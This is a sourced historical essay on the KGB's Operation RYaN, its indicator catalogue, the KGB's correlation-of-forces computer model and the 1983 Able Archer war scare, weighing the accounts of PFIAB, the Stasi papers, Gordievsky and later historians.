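# The KGB's RYaN computer model and the 1983 nuclear war scare

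## The KGB's search for signs of a surprise nuclear attack

Operation RYaN was a worldwide effort by the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service, to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and its NATO allies. RYaN is the Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack." Yuri Andropov, then chairman of the KGB, announced the operation to his officers in 1981, and it continued until at least April 1989. KGB officers abroad worked from stations called residencies, usually inside Soviet embassies. They watched for indicators, events that might precede an attack, such as an evacuation or a sudden drive for blood donors, and reported them to Moscow. The KGB also ran a computer model that scored Soviet power against American power, but no public document shows that the model scored the officers' reports.

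As Soviet ambassador in Budapest during the Hungarian uprising of 1956, Andropov saw how fast a communist government could lose control, and he helped to suppress the revolt. Ben Macintyre, in a book extract that CrimeReads published as *Oleg Gordievsky, the Greatest Spy You've Never Heard Of*, thinks this experience probably did more than any analysis of world affairs to convince Andropov that a sudden blow could destroy the Soviet Union. Andropov succeeded Leonid Brezhnev as Soviet leader in November 1982, and until his death in February 1984 he would have had to act on the findings of the search he had ordered.

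It is unclear how literally Andropov believed in the danger. Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote in his memoirs that Andropov was probably the only leader he had served who thought an attack could come at any moment. But in July 1981, two months after launching the operation, Andropov told the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war". He said they wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting, then added, "Maybe I am wrong." Both remarks appear in a set of documents from the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington that collects declassified papers.

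### Minutes of warning, and the wish for days

RYaN was the KGB's search for strategic warning of a nuclear attack. Strategic warning is evidence, available days or longer ahead, that an enemy is preparing to attack or has decided to. The KGB wanted it because tactical warning, which comes from satellites and radar after missiles have been launched, gave Soviet leaders only minutes to respond.

The fullest American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), which US officials released in part in 2015. According to the board, Soviet radars before the early 1980s could probably give about 13 minutes' warning of missiles launched from American soil and 5 to 15 minutes' warning of those launched from submarines. New radars in 1981 and full satellite coverage of the American missile fields in 1983 raised the warning time to about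 30 minutes for land-based missiles and a little over 15 for submarine missiles. In late 1983, NATO began to deploy the Pershing II, a ballistic missile, in West Germany. By Soviet calculations, it probably cut the warning of a first strike on Moscow to about 8 minutes.

The board added in a footnote that the Pershing II had a range of 1,800 kilometres and would not have reached Moscow from its planned sites in West Germany. Warsaw Pact sources credited it with a range of 2,500 kilometres, high accuracy and a warhead that could penetrate the earth. Such a missile would have threatened the command bunkers around the capital. In January 1983 Andropov told the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel that the missiles could reach Soviet territory in close to six minutes. Later writers, including Macintyre, often give six minutes as the flight time to Moscow without mentioning the missile's range.

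Even without the Pershing, the leadership would usually have had at most ten minutes to confer, agree and send orders, possibly while on the way to a bunker. Probably no more than three politicians could authorise a launch. Waiting to retaliate until after the attack was unattractive because the Soviet Union kept no bombers on runway alert and had only about 15 to 18 percent of its missile submarines on patrol or heading there at any time. Missiles in silos could be launched quickly once ordered.

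The first Pershing missiles arrived more than two years after Andropov's announcement, so they cannot have started RYaN by themselves. But NATO's plan to field them was already public, and it added to other Soviet worries. Soviet military intelligence interpreted a nuclear directive that President Carter signed in 1980 as preparation for a sudden strike. After Ronald Reagan took office, American warships sailed close to Soviet waters and launched aircraft that flew toward Soviet airspace and turned back at the last minute.

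### From the conference of 1981 to the London telegram

Work on the idea began before the announcement. In 1979 the KGB assigned a research institute coordinated by its foreign intelligence arm to find new ways to get early notice of a first strike, according to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated papers from the Stasi, the East German state security ministry, with commentary by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer.

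On 25 March 1981 Andropov told KGB officers that foreign intelligence must not miss the enemy's "preparations for a nuclear strike". On 25 May, with Brezhnev present, he repeated this to a conference of senior KGB managers from across the country, and this time he called it the service's main objective. Stasi notes show that the conference also dealt with trouble inside the Soviet bloc, from terrorism to the economy, and that the general demand was for no surprises.

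Andropov ordered a special institute inside the KGB to define the task, draw up a plan and have the first requirements ready for the residencies by November 1981. Its staff asked for more time but did not get it. According to PFIAB, some officers in the field thought the resulting requirements were poorly conceived and blamed the deadlines. Andropov also wanted the allied services to join the search. He had approached the Czechoslovak interior minister about this early in 1981, and he later went to Prague to complain about the response.

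In 1982 headquarters followed up with formal instructions to its officers in the United States and, within a month, a shorter version to those in Western Europe. Some of the information it requested was what any intelligence service would want, such as NATO's war plans and the arrangements for the president's airborne command post. Headquarters also wanted information on the flow of money and gold on Wall Street and the movement of fine jewellery and rare paintings. When Brezhnev died that November, the KGB put residencies in at least two Soviet missions on alert until the funeral, apparently because it feared the Americans would exploit the change of leader.

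The best-known document of the operation is a telegram of 17 February 1983 from KGB headquarters to the head of the London residency, Arkadi Guk. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who secretly worked for British intelligence, carried it out of the embassy in his pocket. Headquarters attached a list of 7 "immediate" and 13 "prospective" tasks. Some, due in June or September 1983, required officers to find out where government leaders would go in a war, where the civil defence shelters were, and how much blood the blood banks held. Two tasks began immediately, watching government bodies and watching counter-intelligence services that would have a part in a nuclear war. The residency had to report on these two tasks at least every two weeks. It had to report even when it had nothing new, which the KGB had never required of its residencies before.

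Headquarters assumed that 7 to 10 days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the strike itself. In that time the allies would have to consult one another in secret, move nuclear weapons and ready their civil defence, and each of these steps might be detectable. An officer who noticed the first steps could give headquarters a week's warning instead of 8 minutes. Fortnightly reports were too slow, because the whole sequence could start and finish between two of them. Timely warning therefore depended on urgent messages, which headquarters requested in some cases, such as a sudden jump in the number of blood donor centres or the price of blood.

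How Moscow meant to use the week's notice is disputed. According to the telegram, the Soviet Union needed a "period of anticipation" for "retaliatory measures". The National Security Archive takes this to mean a preemptive strike, an attack launched because the other side seems about to attack. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer and one of the three commentators on the Stasi papers, thinks the logic of the operation supports that reading. In Soviet exercises, Soviet forces regularly struck just before a NATO nuclear attack. But the navy also needed several days to bring submarines in port to full readiness, and dispersing bombers took hours or days, so a government that only wanted its forces to survive would have asked for the same notice.

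Headquarters also warned that NATO might use manoeuvres or training as cover for the attack. Nine months later, Moscow sent its residencies further telegrams during the NATO exercise Able Archer 83.

### The catalogue of indicators

The list of possible indicators grew, and in October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, said that the institute had filled seven binders with them. A version that the KGB passed to the Stasi survives in translation as *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984). By May 1986, according to Schaefer and colleagues, the list held 292 indicators in five areas.

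The compilers divided each area into a few broad tasks, broke each task into the main measures an enemy would take, and listed small signs that an observer might notice for most of the measures. Under civil defence, for example, one task is to notice medical preparations for a nuclear counterattack. One measure under that task is a rise in blood donation, which has six signs, including appeals for donors on radio and television and new collections in rural areas where evacuees might go.

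| Area | Examples from the 1984 catalogue |
|---|---|
| Political | An unusual number of official cars in the White House parking lot; former presidents arriving in Washington; officials leaving dinners and balls unexpectedly and all at once; word to the US National Archives to protect the most important documents |
| Military | Pershing and Lance missile batteries moving to their areas of operation; nuclear weapons leaving storage for the units; two or three missile submarines sailing from Holy Loch in Scotland |
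| Intelligence services | Western efforts to pin down the exact whereabouts of Soviet leaders; mass destruction of papers at NATO embassies in Moscow; closer surveillance of Soviet citizens abroad |
| Civil defence | Mass blood drives; hospitals discharging as many patients as they can; the largest museums closing, perhaps with repairs as the excuse |
| Economic | Big banks moving assets to Switzerland; mass slaughter of livestock and long-term storage of the meat; AT&T's telecommunications headquarters moving to an underground shelter in New Jersey |

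The catalogue's compilers gave observers mixed guidance on military exercises. In two places they asked for reports of unusual activity at NATO headquarters unconnected with the alliance's large staff exercises, in effect telling observers to discount the exercises. In another they listed troops held at high readiness "under the pretext to conduct exercises". An officer who saw NATO staffs working through the night during an exercise could have found support in the catalogue for either ignoring or reporting this activity.

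In 1986 the Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators (77 percent) "to varying degree". That figure is hard to assess without knowing what covering an indicator involved. Fischer points out that it also doesn't show whether the results pointed toward war or away from it.

Fischer has a more basic objection to the scheme. The KGB and the Stasi wanted an agent close enough to the American leadership to report the decision to attack, and watching for outward signs was a substitute. In 1986 the East Germans admitted they had no such agent. The signs seemed to Fischer to belong to an earlier age, when states had to mobilise armies and prepare their populations before they could attack. He suspects that the institute had little experience of warning work and reused the lessons of June 1941, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union by surprise. Other signs, such as stockpiling oil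 and slaughtering cattle, looked to him like the Warsaw Pact's own preparations for war. About a third of American strategic forces stood on permanent alert and could have fired without any of these preparations. He also found no evidence that either service had ranked the indicators, weighted them or decided how many should trigger an alarm.

Nate Jones of the National Security Archive, writing in the same collection, judges the list more favourably. Until the Stasi papers came out, readers knew it mainly from the extracts that Gordievsky had published, and Jones thinks the full catalogue makes the operation look "more rational and effective". He cites the observers' success in finding and following two presidential aircraft with electronics built to work in a nuclear war, part of a secret American programme to keep the government running after an attack. Jones had already argued, in *The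 1983 War Scare* (2013), that some of the tasks in the London telegram were very poor guides, while others, above all the watch on missile depots, might have revealed a real attack. He also noted that by February 1985 the CIA was drawing up its own list of indicators for the Warsaw Pact.

Jones is right that many of the entries are sensible, and the jokes about museums and cattle have given people a lopsided picture. Finding the president's aircraft shows that the observers were good at collecting facts, but not that anyone in Moscow could tell from those facts whether an attack was coming. The full catalogue does not refute this part of Fischer's criticism. Many of the entries describe events that would happen in any tense month of the Cold War, such as harsher propaganda against Moscow, expulsions of Soviet staff and tighter security at bases.

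### How the reporting fed itself

By the summer of 1983, PFIAB found, none of the London officers who worked on political reporting for RYaN believed an attack was near. Guk thought the demands were ridiculous and paid them lip service. Two officers told him that Moscow was wrong about American intentions. They also suspected that the residency was partly to blame, because it had been trying to satisfy headquarters by sending alarming reports about Western military preparations.

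In rough outline, the process described began when KGB headquarters sent officers a list of events it expected before an attack. Officers looked for these events and, in a large open country, found some of them. They had orders to report what they found, and contradicting the leadership was bad for their careers, so they didn't add that they thought the events meant nothing. KGB practice was also to leave out the specific source, so a newspaper clipping could look much the same in Moscow as a tip from an agent. When a report matched the list, headquarters took it as support for the fear behind the list and asked for more.

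The documented examples date from 1984. In March of that year Guk told the officer in charge of RYaN material to report a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The residency had learned of the exercise from a British newspaper. It sent the report to Moscow as a top-priority cable labelled "of strategic importance", a format it had not used for more than three years. The same month a junior officer heard a BBC report about cruise missiles and sent a second urgent message on his own initiative.

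The KGB's London residency reported a local campaign for blood donors because blood drives were on Moscow's list of signs to watch for. In March 1984 headquarters praised the residency's work and singled out this report as especially interesting. The E-International Relations article *Did Oleg Gordievsky's Espionage Hasten the End of the Cold War?* points out that British donors are unpaid and that donor campaigns are regular events. Yet in its 1983 telegram headquarters had asked for the price of blood and any change in it. According to the CrimeReads extract, nobody in the residencies dared to correct the mistake. The report also did not compare the campaign with the number of blood drives in an ordinary month. A drive could have been a warning only if there were normally fewer of them, and an officer who gave the usual number would have shown that his report was worthless.

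These cables came four months after Able Archer 83, so they cannot explain what Soviet commanders did during it. The complaint to Guk suggests that the habit was older than the surviving examples, but it is uncertain how much it alarmed Moscow. The London residency often failed to send its fortnightly reports, and headquarters had to keep reminding it. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, later dismissed the operation as a kind of window dressing, amounting to regular assurances that no country was about to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. Such reports would have caused little alarm.

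Some officials in the East saw the danger at the time. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi's spy chief, Markus Wolf, that the indicators needed revision and spoke of "the problem of not getting deceived". Wolf added in a note that somebody had to keep checking whether a development was really a crisis. The KGB responded largely by expanding RYaN. It created 300 posts for the program and, in July 1984, a coordinating division of 50 officers, and then had trouble finding people with the right training.

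### Gordievsky and the papers that support him

For years almost everything the public knew about RYaN came from Gordievsky. He rose to second in command of the London residency, escaped to Britain, and in 1991 published a selection of KGB cables with the historian Christopher Andrew. Writers on the subject do not always mention that the book reproduces only the first page of the February 1983 telegram in facsimile. The remaining pages, including the list of tasks, appear in English translation, with no Russian text to check them against.

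Other records have since supported the outline of Gordievsky's account. The KGB's annual reports for 1981 and 1982 describe stronger intelligence work to prevent a sudden outbreak of war and give priority to the danger of a nuclear attack, although they do not mention the joint work with Soviet military intelligence that Gordievsky described. The text of Andropov's May 1981 speech, found in the KGB archive in Ukraine, confirms that he gave the order in front of Brezhnev, though he did not use the name RYaN. The Stasi papers record the name, the staffing and the catalogue, and Bulgarian and Czech sources confirm that allied services took part. Gordievsky's British handlers debriefed him about 150 times and, by Fischer's account, found no significant errors.

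Gordievsky believed that the operation began to wind down in mid-1984, but the Stasi papers show that it was growing then, after he had lost access to the cables. There is still little evidence about the London residency apart from his account. PFIAB lists him among its sources, and much of what the board and Macintyre report about skeptical officers and newspaper cables probably comes from him, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

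East Germany did not begin systematic collection for RYaN until Mielke ordered it in February 1985. The monthly KGB summaries that Schaefer and colleagues published from the Stasi papers run from August 1986 to April 1989. At the time of publication, no monthly summary for November 1983 had been found.

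## The computer model and its score of Soviet strength

The KGB's computer model went on line in 1979 and was already in use when headquarters sent the residencies their first RYaN requirements in November 1981. It measured what Soviet officials called the correlation of forces, the overall balance of military, economic and political power between the two sides. As Fischer explained in *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), a CIA monograph, Marxist theorists of the 1970s believed that this balance had a scientific basis and had turned permanently in their favour. A falling score therefore contradicted Soviet doctrine, in addition to worrying the generals.

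Most public information about the model comes from a few pages of PFIAB's 1990 report. The board called both the model and the operation VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack." The shared name is probably one reason later writers confused the two.

### An index of national power

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s. Later in the decade, the agency reportedly told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without such a model, because Western technology was advancing and relations with the United States were growing more complicated. The Politburo approved the idea.

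Military and economic specialists built the program around a database of 40,000 weighted elements. PFIAB did not know what the individual elements were, but had heard that they came from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, with help from prominent economists and military experts elsewhere in the government. The State Planning Committee supplied classified figures on the state budget, the labour pool, natural resources and currency reserves. The staff could calculate the balance at any time and reportedly sent the Politburo a monthly report.

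The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it. At first some KGB officers were optimistic that technological progress would gradually improve the Soviet position, but by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The last column of the table gives each score as a ratio.

| Score | What it meant, according to PFIAB | American power relative to Soviet power |
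|---|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety | 1.4 times |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike | 1.7 times |
| 45 | The model's result in 1984 | 2.2 times |
| 40 | The critical threshold; below it, dangerously inferior | 2.5 times |

A program of this kind computes a composite index. It weights many measurements by their judged importance and combines them into one number. The specialists who built the model presumably chose the weights. The board wrote that the software "continually reevaluated the data", which most likely means that it recalculated the score when the staff entered new figures. There is no evidence that the program learned its weights from data, and it is hard to see what data it could have learned from, since no nuclear power had ever launched a nuclear attack on another.

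The public record does not include the weights or the formula, and the choice of weights can affect an index as much as the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Soviet military power was 80 percent of the American level and Soviet economic power was 30 percent. If the designers gave military power 30 percent of the weight and the economy 70 percent, the score would be 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45. Raising the economy's weight to 80 percent would lower the score to 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40, the critical threshold, without any change in either country.

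The Second World War was an odd guide for this purpose. It lasted six years, and labour, raw materials and factories did much to decide it. A nuclear first strike might be over within an hour, and its success would depend on how many of the victim's missiles survived and whether anyone was left to order their launch. A country with a weak economy and well-protected missiles could score badly on such an index and still be a very bad target for a first strike.

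### From weakness to attack

The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might be inclined to launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. On that assumption, a low enough score meant danger, and the model's comparison of national power could give strategic warning by showing when that danger was approaching. A 1988 National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement by the American intelligence agencies, connected the assumption to a widespread Soviet belief that clear American superiority was "inherently unstable".

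The assumption that the United States might strike if it became markedly stronger overall was weak. The United States had been the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949 and had not used them against the Soviet Union. Andropov himself had suggested to Mielke in 1981 that the Americans wanted superiority in order to win without fighting. But according to PFIAB, officers at KGB headquarters generally agreed with the assumption, although many senior specialists had serious reservations about some of Andropov's views.

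The alarm could have gone off without a single hostile act by the United States. The following example starts from the reported score of 45 for 1984, but its growth rates are invented, and it treats the score as a simple ratio of Soviet to American power. If Soviet power had stayed constant while American power grew by 3 percent a year, the score after *t* years would have been 45/1.03^*t*. It would have been 43.7 after one year, 42.4 after two, 41.2 after three and 39.98 after four, which puts it just below the critical threshold of 40 by 1988. If Soviet power had instead grown by 2 percent a year, the score would have fallen below 40 after a little more than twelve years.

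The model would also have given no warning if an American president had ordered an attack while the score stood at a comfortable 70.

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The board did not report any further step with confidence.

### Where the agents' reports went

The model that PFIAB described measured Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength, so a score of 45 meant that the Soviet Union was 45 percent as strong as the United States. In a common account, the model instead calculated the probability of an attack from the agents' observations.

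The confusion has some basis in the board's own wording. Its executive summary described the VRYAN program as part of an effort to collect data and analyse it by computer. Later the board wrote that even innocuous news stories, such as the London residency's report on blood donors, found their way into "the data base", the same term it had used for the model's 40,000 elements. So some material from the residencies may have ended up in the model. But a blood drive has no obvious place in an index of national power, and the term could equally have meant a file of reports at headquarters.

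The dates suggest two separate systems, since the model was running for about two years before any residency had RYaN requirements to fulfil. Their results also seem to have reached the Politburo by different routes. The model's reports went there once a month. The residencies' cables supplied material for the Politburo's daily briefing books, according to Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington whom Fischer cites.

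East German records show that the KGB was still working out how to handle its agents' reports in 1983 and 1984. According to the Stasi's *About the Talks with Comrade V. A. Kryuchkov* (1983), Kryuchkov said that October that the KGB was still working on the RYaN problem but had made no central decisions. Ten months later Shapkin described the new RYaN division to the Stasi, and Wolf recorded the talks in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984). Two employees at a time were to monitor the indicators around the clock, which would require about 15 posts. Other staff would judge whether events amounted to a crisis. Shapkin also wanted technology that could transmit and evaluate the incoming reports in real time, and he said the KGB had revised its research and procurement plans to get it. He did not mention a model that already scored the reports, which would be strange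 if one had been in service since 1979.

In the collection by Schaefer and colleagues, Jones interprets Shapkin's remark about technology as a reference to the computer that tracked the correlation of forces. On Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, he had called it only "a possible reference to a primitive computer". The earlier wording was better because the passage does not mention a computer, and Shapkin was talking about the handling of incoming reports.

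The model differed most from the indicators in having weighted elements and a threshold of 40. Fischer found no weights or threshold for the indicators.

### Trouble with computers

During the same visit in August 1984, the Stasi showed Shapkin some of its own computer applications. He advised his hosts to begin with a realistic blueprint and to settle the mathematical logic, the programming language and the compatibility of the whole system. Otherwise, he warned, Soviet experience suggested that such projects might never get built. Wolf's note records this warning as part of Shapkin's advice, although Jones attributes it to Wolf and takes it as a snide East German comment on Soviet computing. Coming from Shapkin, the warning is better evidence of Soviet difficulties, since a KGB general had little reason to invent failures in front of an ally.

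The Stasi still wanted more talks with the KGB about developing "computer-based systems to assess the respective situation". Fischer concluded in his comments for Schaefer and colleagues that the two services apparently never solved their problems with software and algorithms.

These complaints are a reason for caution about how well a database of 40,000 elements ran on Soviet machines of the 1970s, but they do not prove that the KGB's model worked badly, because they concern the handling of indicators and the Stasi's own projects. PFIAB assumed that the system had been very expensive to build and maintain, given the state of Soviet computer technology.

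### An account with its sources blacked out

Important American information about the model became available in the spring of 1987, from a source whose identity the censors have removed. CIA analysts judged the model's existence "likely" and thought it might have contributed to a war scare inside the Soviet government from 1981 until about 1985. The 1988 estimate went further and described its information as reliable and consistent, though incomplete. It discussed this information in an annex that very few officials were allowed to read. By 1990 PFIAB treated the model's existence as fact but hedged many of the details with "reportedly". The released text does not make clear whether those details came from one informant or several.

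The deletions most affect the most dramatic claims. In one sentence the board wrote that the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks of its score falling below 40. The censors removed the beginning of that sentence, including the attribution, so it could have described an approved plan, an official's opinion or a rumour an informant had heard. The censors also removed the opening of the sentence in which the board called the Soviets "highly dependent on a computer model". Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* reproduced that sentence without showing the gap, under a headline that said the program "helped it decide when to launch a nuclear war".

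The board contributed to that impression. In the executive summary of its report, it described a program that would warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a preemptive attack "might be justified". It was much more cautious in the body of the report, where it wrote that it had no evidence that the Politburo ever made contingency plans based on the scores, and that the model apparently had no link to military operational plans.

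Two other accounts give partial support. Fischer wrote in 1997 that the KGB's foreign intelligence arm had used a computer program, developed several years earlier, to prepare an estimate of world trends in early 1981, and had concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. This fits the board's description and was published 18 years before the board's report became public. But Fischer relied on a 1995 newspaper article by William T. Lee, who may have drawn on the same American intelligence as the board. Much later, officials were still inconsistent about whether the subject was secret. In 2020 The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, obtained a paragraph that censors had withheld from another of Fischer's articles. It described a 1981 KGB estimate, apparently the same one.

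In the other account, Gordievsky reported a large computer model that assigned numbers and relative weights to the correlation of forces, but he placed it in the Defence Ministry, not the KGB. He also listed psychological factors alongside the military and economic ones. The Soviet government may have had two such models, or one of the accounts may be wrong about who owned the model. Calculations of this type were at least not confined to the KGB. In November 1983 American defence and intelligence officials circulated an article about a Soviet method that had "cataloged and computerized" the correlation of forces.

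### How much the score mattered

PFIAB suspected that the model especially appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. They might have found a program highly credible if it seemed scientific and reduced a confusing balance to numbers, particularly when they were growing more afraid of a surprise attack. Soviet doctrine could have made a bad score more dangerous, since military writers insisted that launching massed nuclear strikes first would give a side an overwhelming advantage. These are plausible inferences about what such leaders would probably have thought, but the board cited no leader who said he trusted the model.

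The timing gives the idea some support, because the KGB's gloomy estimate came a few months before Andropov announced RYaN in 1981. But Fischer called the estimate "more of a long-range forecast than a storm warning" and thought it did not explain such an extraordinary alert. He suggested that American naval and air operations near the Soviet Union may have been the missing cause. A group of technocrats also reportedly persuaded Andropov that the country would keep falling behind in economic power and science, so he could have reached the model's conclusion without it. The 1988 estimate describes the model's results only as a possible factor in the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

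PFIAB used American computer simulations that approximated the KGB's model to suggest what Soviet leaders might have learned from it. In these simulations, only a fraction of Soviet strategic forces survived a coordinated surprise attack. The board believed that the KGB's model would have shown the surviving forces delivering only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that the Soviet military needed for its wartime objectives.

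This inference is doubtful. Calculating how many weapons would survive an attack is different from comparing the overall power of two countries, and nothing in the public description of the model shows that it did both. A quarter of 6,100 warheads is also about 1,500, which would have been far too few for Soviet war plans but enough to retaliate on an enormous scale. In December 1987 American analysts judged that Soviet leaders were confident they could retaliate massively, though PFIAB considered this judgement probably wrong.

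The leaders also seem not to have relied on the score. At a Politburo meeting in May 1983, Andropov asked his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to assess American intentions. Gromyko gave political reasons for doubting a first strike. He thought the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason, and that Canada, Britain, France and West Germany would oppose it.

In 1984 the score was 45, only five points above the critical threshold. Yet by PFIAB's account, the KGB's sense of urgency about a surprise attack was fading by the middle of that year, even as the RYaN bureaucracy expanded. In November Konstantin Chernenko, Andropov's successor, agreed to resume arms talks with the United States. Leaders who took the score as a sign that an attack was near would probably have behaved differently. The board wrote that the extent of the model's influence on the Politburo was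 "not clear". The 1984 score is the only actual result it reported, so the score during Able Archer 83 is unknown.

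## Able Archer 83 and the dispute over how close war came

Able Archer 83 was a NATO command-post exercise, a drill in which headquarters practise orders and messages largely without moving troops. In November 1983, staffs from Turkey to England rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence routinely monitored Able Archer, which NATO held every autumn at the end of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of exercises that did move troops. This time, some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and Moscow asked its intelligence stations abroad to look for signs of an attack. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared a real first strike.

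### A rehearsal for nuclear war

According to the historian Simon Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), NATO's planners based the exercise script on the tensions of the time. In the script, proxy wars in Iran, Syria and Yemen draw in Soviet troops, who go on to invade Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. On 4 November the Soviet army crosses into West Germany, using chemical weapons. NATO responds with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe, and when these fail to stop the advance, it launches an all-out attack on the Warsaw Pact.

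According to a British intelligence report of March 1984, reprinted by the National Security Archive (2025), NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war, and headquarters sent more messages to the units below them. In earlier years, the scenario had forces at General Alert from the beginning. In 1983, messages sent before the exercise moved them on paper from normal readiness through the alert phases to General Alert. The National Security Archive (2013) counted at least four new elements in the exercise.

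A Soviet analyst comparing the radio traffic with that of earlier years would have found unfamiliar formats and heard NATO apparently moving gradually towards war, rather than starting the exercise already at war. PFIAB thought these changes probably increased Soviet anxieties. But Geli Batenin of the Soviet General Staff later said that Soviet listeners followed the hourly signal NATO used to test its nuclear release circuits, and that they believed they would recognise a real order.

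Miles found no evidence that Margaret Thatcher took part in the exercise, although some accounts say Western leaders did. Her diary for that week is full of other meetings, including two days in Bonn. He also writes that the White House kept President Reagan and other senior figures out to show that this was only a rehearsal. He bases this on an October 1989 interview with Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser. But at about the same time, McFarlane told PFIAB that he could not remember hearing anything about Able Archer while in office.

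The sources also disagree about the exercise's dates. The British report gives 2 to 11 November, but a US Air Force report written just after the exercise puts the start on the 7th. Nate Jones and Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, argued about this in an exchange of letters, *War Scare* (2017). Jones thinks the longer period includes the script's backstory, imaginary events set before NATO staffs began to practise. Barrass prefers 2 November because the Soviet General Staff chose that day to put some of its forces on higher alert. They agree that the nuclear release procedures began on 7 November.

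### The Soviet alert

Soviet preparations began before the exercise. In October the 4th Air Army, a Soviet force based in Poland, received new time limits for loading nuclear weapons onto aircraft: 25 minutes for one weapon and 40 for two. It apparently practised meeting them during an inspection by Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff. PFIAB dated the first significant preparations for Able Archer itself to 20 October, but censors removed the details.

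From 4 to 10 November the Soviet air forces suspended all flights except intelligence missions. PFIAB thought they probably wanted as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The pause overlapped with the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November, so American analysts at first saw nothing odd in it. During the pause, Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers. Some went over the Norwegian, North, Baltic and Barents Seas, probably to see whether the US Navy was moving forward.

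Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went to heightened readiness. PFIAB's list includes round-the-clock readiness, the assignment of priority targets and the transport of nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would use them. The censors cut the lines that introduce this list, so it is unclear which units took which steps. American intelligence noticed fully armed MiG-23 fighters on air-defence alert in East Germany only after the flight suspension had lasted nearly a week.

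On 8 or 9 November KGB headquarters sent a telegram asking its residencies in Western Europe to report on the increased alert status of American bases and to check for signs of an impending nuclear attack. Soviet military intelligence sent similar messages to its own stations. By 11 November the Soviet alert was apparently over, and air units in East Germany went back to normal flight training. That day the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, told senior officers in Moscow that "no enemy intrigues will catch us unawares".

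### Perroots advises against a response

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe at Ramstein, West Germany, reported the unusual Soviet activity to his commander, General Billy Minter. Minter asked whether to raise the real alert level of American forces. Perroots said they should watch carefully, but that there was "insufficient evidence to justify increasing our real alert posture", and Minter left the alert level unchanged.

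Perroots grew less comfortable with this advice as he learned more. In January 1989, shortly before he retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, he circulated a memorandum, *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989). He described the exercise as "relatively benign" but asked what might have happened if the United States had begun to ready its forces as a precaution. If he had known in 1983 what he learned later, he wrote, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given" (quoted by the National Security Archive). PFIAB called his 1983 decision fortunate but ill-informed.

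His question is a good one because the KGB's telegram told residencies to look for a higher state of alert at American bases. If Minter had ordered one, they could have reported it truthfully, and headquarters would have had evidence of a real military measure in addition to the blood drives and newspaper clippings. Two senior CIA officials who answered the memorandum in 1989 also worried that another officer in Perroots's position might recommend a precautionary alert, with "serious escalatory consequences".

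Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) also went beyond the memorandum's evidence when it said that Soviet crews had loaded nuclear bombs onto aircraft. Perroots wrote that the alert of the 4th Air Army "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, replied that the passage in question describes aircraft carrying a pod for jamming enemy electronics, which does not prove that they also carried live nuclear weapons. He is right about that passage, though he does not discuss PFIAB's report of helicopters moving nuclear weapons to the units. Such a delivery is a serious step, but it does not show that crews loaded the weapons onto aircraft.

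### What the KGB's search and its computer contributed

The telegram of 8 or 9 November directly connects RYaN to Able Archer. The London residency took it as a sign that headquarters was concerned about a surprise attack, and its request matched the indicators that RYaN officers had already been ordered to watch.

The evidence for the telegram comes mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, who could not remember on which of the two days he saw it. Miles points out that nobody has found it in an archive and that KGB officers then in Washington do not recall it. The lack of a copy is a weakness, although the KGB's archives have never been generally open. The Washington officers' failure to recall it matters less, since the telegram went to Western Europe, according to PFIAB. PFIAB also cited another Warsaw Pact intelligence officer, who was seeking information on a major NATO exercise at about that time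 under a year-old order from Moscow to look for preparations for an American strike.

Mark Kramer, another historian who doubts the war scare, suggests instead that KGB sources picked up and reported unfounded rumours about the exercise, and that Gordievsky misread the result. Miles finds this convincing. Kramer's explanation would account for a false report of an American alert, but it explains less well why headquarters would have sent out a request for more information.

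Miles argues more broadly against RYaN's importance, saying that it was still a research project in November 1983 and that nobody would therefore have trusted it as grounds for a preemptive strike. He cites the unfinished list of indicators, doubts about using computers in intelligence work, and Kryuchkov's remark a month before the exercise that the central decisions were still to come. But the residencies could collect reports before the system for analysing them was finished, and the London residency had been under orders since February to report every two weeks.

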